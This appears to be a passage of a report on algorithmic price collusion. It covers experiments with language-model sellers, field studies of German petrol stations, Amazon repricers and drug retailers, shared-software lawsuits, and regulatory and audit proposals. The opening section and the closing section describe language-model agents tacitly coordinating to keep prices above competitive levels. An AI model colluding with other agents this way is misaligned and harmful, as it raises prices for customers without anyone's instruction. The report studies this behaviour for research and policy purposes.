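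The opening prices are the best evidence for habits from training. Across 220 cases for each model, Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude always at 2.50, before either had any experience to learn from. The instructions may have contributed, since they allowed prices from 0 to 5 and 2.50 is the midpoint. Running the same market with a different range would measure this effect. These sellers started above the monopoly price, so unlike Q-learners, they did not have to discover high prices. It remains to be explained why they stopped cutting prices before they reached the Nash level.

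The agents' experience during play helps determine where prices settle. Half of the markets with four DeepSeek sellers ended near the Nash price and half ended between 1.6 and 2.2, depending on how the early rounds went, even though all the sellers had the same model and instructions. To test the influence of the agents' notes directly, Fish and colleagues rewound their GPT-4 runs to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Since both tests erased the agent's other notes, the opposite results must come from what the sentences said.

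Fear of price wars thus had a modest effect on GPT-4, but it doesn't explain why some models charge more than others. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53% of periods and Claude sellers in 4%, yet markets of four Claude sellers were far more profitable.

No one knows which part of training produces these habits. Fish and colleagues note that developers can't yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular documents, and that training data may include research on collusion, including their own paper. The Calvano market has become a standard test, so a newer model might recognize it. Fish and colleagues made this less likely by multiplying all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10, whereas the four-seller experiment kept the original units. Separating the effect of this research from a general tendency to avoid starting conflicts would require comparing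 models trained with and without the research.

The basic result extends beyond GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. In 21 runs with the first instructions, the average price was 1.79. If both sellers charged that price steadily, the profit index would be about 0.89, slightly above the Q-learners' 0.85. But a result for one model may not hold for another from the same company. GPT-5 nano sellers never settled when they competed only with each other. The four-seller experiment used only the cheapest models with little or no reasoning, and the tests of written bans also used small, fast models, so the model rankings from these experiments are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would price.

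## Observations of deployed pricing systems and the legal response

Researchers studying a real market usually see only the prices, whereas in a laboratory market they also know which program sets each price and what information it receives. In the main field study of pricing software, researchers therefore had to start by working out which sellers used it.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a government unit, which passes the prices on to apps and websites. According to trade publications, pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to the stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the price records to study the software's effect on competition.

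No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how each station priced. Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, summarise the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The team tracked how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, a statistical test picked the week that best divided the station's behaviour into a period before and a period after. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its four weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.

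A search for the week that best divides the record will always find one, even if nothing happened. The method is believable because most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, just as the software reached the market, whereas chance breaks would be spread over the whole period.

Stations that adopt pricing software may also differ from those that don't. A good manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because brands have helped their stations pay for new technology in the past. A brand's decision should not depend on who manages one particular station. The estimate would still be wrong if a brand changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software.

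Better demand forecasts could raise margins without any change in competition, but then margins should also rise at stations with no rivals. The table gives results from the January 2021 draft of the study, which used three markers instead of four and treated each postcode as a market. The margin is the retail price minus the wholesale price.

| Stations compared | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
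| Adopter with no rival in its postcode | none that is statistically significant |
| Adopter with rivals in its postcode | up 0.9 cents per litre |
| Two-station market, one adopts | none |
| Two-station market, both adopt | up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

In the last group, prices rose by 4 cents per litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. The highest prices charged by adopters without rivals fell.

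Later papers quote different sizes for this effect, partly because the authors' own figures vary. The often-quoted 28% comes from the September 2020 draft. Clark and Ershov, summarizing the accepted paper, give almost 40% for markets of two or three stations where all of them adopted, and about 15% for adopters in general. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which announces a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for the same kind of market. The published abstract gives no percentages, but it confirms that margins rose only for stations with rivals and, in markets of two or three stations, only if all of them adopted.

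### Whether the petrol software learned to collude

In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues read the delay as a sign that the programs were learning. They also found that when both stations used software, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Undercutting wins few customers if a rival matches every cut immediately, and the more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

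The delay is too short for the kind of learning seen in most simulations. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that the German stations changed prices about once an hour, which gives 8,760 pricing periods a year. The Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market needed around a million periods, or more than a century at that rate. Frick tested a faster method, which uses neural networks to apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. It could reach collusive prices in about 50,000 periods, which would still take about six years at one period an hour. In 36% of the tests, the learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

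The stations' programs may have started with some knowledge of the market, since Clark and Ershov report that such software first trains on historical prices, sales and costs. But the data also fit a much simpler explanation, that the programs were instructed to match rivals' price cuts. Such an instruction produces the same reactions without any learning, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015. Managers could also have raised their targets gradually, once they noticed that cutting prices no longer brought in customers.

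Software suppliers reveal little about their methods. A2i Systems, whose software many German stations use, says in *How A2i PriceCast Turns Fuel Pricing Into a Learning Machine* that its program learns continuously, within limits and targets that the customer's staff set. This is a marketing description of the current product, so it is poor evidence about the version sold in 2017.

Clark and Ershov also note that nobody outside the companies can observe which software each station adopted. Rivals using software from the same supplier may not have been independent. The German study is therefore good evidence that pricing software weakened competition between neighbouring stations, but it can't show that independent learners caused this. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software, which would at least show which stations share a supplier.

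### Repricing on Amazon

The software that independent merchants use on Amazon is easier to interpret, because most of it follows simple rules. A merchant chooses how far to undercut the cheapest rival and sets a minimum price. When the price reaches the minimum, one type of rule leaves it there. Another type, called resetting, raises it back to a high level, and merchants who use it hope that rivals will follow.

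Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares prices before and after merchants began to use repricing tools. Merchants who started repricing cut their prices by 17% on average, and market prices fell by about 10%. But when a merchant adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

Musolff's model suggests that the average price over such a cycle equals the monopoly price. For example, if the number of units sold is 20 minus the price and the product costs nothing to supply, a monopolist would charge 10. Two merchants who reset to 16 and then undercut each other in equal steps down to 4 also charge 10 on average. However, cycles were rare in the data, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool.

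The pricing programs in Musolff's data do not learn. The companies that sell them designed the resetting feature to avoid price wars, and merchants choose whether to switch it on. Klein's simulated Q-learners arrived at similar cycles by trial and error, so the shape of a price record doesn't show whether a program learned the cycle or a person designed it. We know that people designed the cycles in Musolff's data because we know how the tools work.

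### Unequal pricing speed

Prices can also rise because one seller's software is faster than another's. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online retailers of pharmaceutical drugs, some of which changed prices far more often than others. The fast retailers used software that followed rules set in advance. Brown and MacKay found that retailers that updated daily charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and those that updated weekly charged about 30% more.

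Speed alone can raise prices, as a small example shows. Suppose each of two firms sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and neither has any costs. If they set prices at the same moment, both charge 0.667 and earn 0.444. Now suppose one firm can change its price at any time and the other only once a week. The slow firm knows that if it raises its price, the fast firm will respond by raising its own a little, so the slow firm charges more than 0.667.

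| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms, equal speed | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Slow firm | 0.714 | 0.446 |
| Fast firm | 0.679 | 0.460 |

Both firms charge more and earn more, although neither punishes the other or looks beyond the current week. As in the drug market, the slow firm charges the higher price.

In a follow-up, Brown and MacKay found that a firm with a fast algorithm can raise prices much further, even if its rival cares only about short-run profit and cannot collude. Customers may end up worse off than under collusion. In simulations, the effect appeared quickly when the slower rival used a simple learning process. Only one firm in such a market has to learn, and it learns its best response to the other firm's fixed pricing rule. The drug data don't prove that speed caused the price differences, since slow retailers may also offer better service or have more loyal customers.

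### When rivals share a supplier

If one program set prices for both sellers in the earlier example to maximize their combined profit, it would choose the high price without needing to learn how a rival behaves. Evidence about shared software is therefore of little use for understanding independent learners, even when the software learns.

The best-known dispute concerns RealPage, which supplies pricing software to American landlords. Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023. The plaintiffs alleged that the software let owners of apartment buildings coordinate on higher rents. A separate suit accused hotel operators in Las Vegas of using a program called Rainmaker in the same way. The alleged arrangement resembles a "hub-and-spoke" cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier instead of talking to each other.

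*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) cites a study by Calder-Wang and Kim of the American rental market, which found that a common algorithm took account of competitors' profits when it set rents. A seller that does this holds back from price cuts that would hurt its rivals. The 2026 paper itself examines batteries that sell power in electricity markets, where a few outside companies provide the bidding software. Where these companies were more concentrated, bids in the same region moved together more closely and varied more within the day. This shows that shared software makes competitors act alike, but similar bids could come from a shared forecast as well as an attempt to raise prices.

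*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that use predictions about each customer to set individual prices. Customers are worse off the more closely the firms' predictions agree. As customers become more sensitive to price, each firm has a stronger incentive to accept less accurate predictions in return for better coordination. Two firms could end up with similar predictions by buying similar software, without ever communicating.

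### The missing agreement

Existing competition law can deal with people who agree to fix prices and then use software to do it, because the agreement itself can be prosecuted. In one British case, sellers of posters on Amazon had formed a cartel and used simple pricing programs to keep to the agreed prices.

Independent learners make no agreement, and Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not break the competition laws of most jurisdictions, even if high prices follow. Courts have looked for communication because collusion between human managers is hard to prove from prices alone. An authority can examine a program directly, so some economists propose prohibiting certain pricing rules, whether or not the firms have communicated.

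A law against collusion would not cover the harm caused when firms update prices at different speeds. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that algorithms can raise prices above the competitive level without collusion, and treat this as a separate problem that needs its own remedies.

Liability is also difficult to assign. In the mixed markets of *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the language model that kept prices high earned less than the models that priced slightly below it. If the law penalized only the seller that raised the price, the seller that profited most would face no penalty.

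European bodies have so far discussed broadly similar options. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, called for more monitoring before any change in the law. It suggested that, if evidence of harm emerged, firms caught in prohibited conduct could have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. It also discussed extending Article 101 of the EU treaty, which bans anticompetitive agreements, to the outside experts who supply the algorithms. In 2019, a British expert panel wrote that a new legal approach might become necessary if further evidence showed algorithms coordinating by themselves. The German petrol study appeared after both reports and provides some of that evidence, though with the gaps already described.

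In the United States, California and New York enacted laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) groups these laws with proposals from Congress and the Department of Justice. It describes these measures as staying within traditional antitrust thinking and trying to suppress hidden communication between algorithms or to require that algorithms be independent.

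Independence alone would not guarantee competitive prices. The two UCB sellers and the reward-inaction learners that locked in by chance were independent, yet they stayed at the high price.

### Testing the program instead

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test suspicious algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any algorithm that punishes price cuts. Such a test needs a careful standard, because competitive firms also cut prices when a rival does. In the example of the fast and slow firms, the most profitable response to a rival's cut of 0.10 is a cut of 0.025. A program that responded with a cut of 0.20 would give up immediate profit, so the larger cut would need another explanation.

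An audit that measures regret does not need to look for punishment. In 2024 and 2025, Hartline and colleagues proposed a statistical test for collusion that uses only the data a program generates while in use. A seller fails if it kept charging a price when another would clearly have earned more against its rivals' actual prices. The two sellers from the earlier examples would therefore fail if they stayed at the high price, whether by strategy or by accident. A program that passes has low swap regret, which rules out collusion in Nisan and Zerah's market if every seller has it.

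Such an audit is difficult because the auditor has to estimate what other prices would have earned. Suppose a seller charges its usual price on 95% of plays and another, chosen at random, on 5%. If payoffs are random, either 0 or 1, and average 0.80 at the rarer price and 0.75 at the usual one, the auditor needs about 260 trials of the rarer price, or around 5,000 plays in total, to distinguish this gap from luck. A seller that never varies its price provides no such data, so an authority would have to estimate demand some other way or order the seller to experiment.

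Passing the audit does not guarantee low prices either. In the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied, a seller with no swap regret charged almost the monopoly price because its rival ignored it and priced at random. That seller would pass an audit, but its rival would fail because it could have earned nearly 1 per play instead of 0.37 by slightly undercutting. In the example of unequal speed, both firms would probably pass, although both charge more than they would at equal speed. The fast firm has no regret, and the slow firm's regret is only about 0.002, less than half a percent of its profit.

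### Why a ban on all information exchange may go too far

Hartline, Wang and Zhang argue that a rule against every exchange of valuable information between algorithms would also prohibit good learning. Their argument starts from correlated equilibrium, which players without swap regret approach. This is a pattern of joint play in which no player could gain by replacing one of its actions with another every time it would play the first.

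Suppose two ice-cream vendors each choose between the beach and the station. If they go to different places, the one at the beach earns 4 and the other earns 3. If they go to the same place, each earns 1. If they take turns at the beach, each earns 3.5 on average, and either would earn less on any day they broke the pattern alone. A vendor who went to the beach every day while the other kept alternating would average only 2.5. Each vendor therefore gains 1 per day on average from knowing whose turn it is, even if they never speak and alternate only out of habit.

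An equilibrium is "information-value-free" if every player could do equally well with some fixed action. This is true when one vendor is always at the beach and the other is always at the station, and it is true of every Nash equilibrium. Hartline and colleagues prove that for any learner without swap regret, and any opponent from a broad class whose members change their behaviour gradually, there are games in which their record of play never comes close to an information-value-free equilibrium. In those games the learners inevitably produce useful information about each other, although each responds only to its own payoffs. A law against producing such information would therefore ban the learners that pass a regret audit.

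How much this matters for pricing is less clear. The theorem establishes that such games exist, but not that ordinary price competition is one of them. In Nisan and Zerah's two-seller market, learners without swap regret end up close to the Nash price, where little valuable information should remain. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that learners provably reach Nash equilibrium in some families of games relevant to collusion.

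Their argument also concerns information that arises as each program reacts to its own results. It does not justify letting competitors send confidential rents or sales figures to a common supplier. A law could ban such sharing without requiring that one seller's prices contain no information about another's. The theorem is therefore a much weaker objection to rules on shared data than to a ban on all implicit information.

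### Language-model agents in use

Companies already use language-model agents to answer customers, process documents and write code. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that these agents are beginning to interact across organizations, some with unknown counterparts on the open internet. They warn that failures can arise between agents that no single organization can control.

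As of late 2026, there seems to be no field study showing that deployed language-model agents have tacitly coordinated on prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, describes collusion between such agents as established "at least in the laboratory". The field evidence it cites concerns petrol stations, online drug retailers and Amazon merchants, not language models. The absence of a known case is weak evidence that coordination isn't happening, because to find one a researcher would need to know which sellers use an agent, when they started, which model it runs on and what instructions it has. The German researchers could infer adoption from a sudden change in pricing around the time new software came onto the market. Adoption would be harder to infer where an agent replaces older pricing software, since the seller may already have been changing its prices quickly and often.
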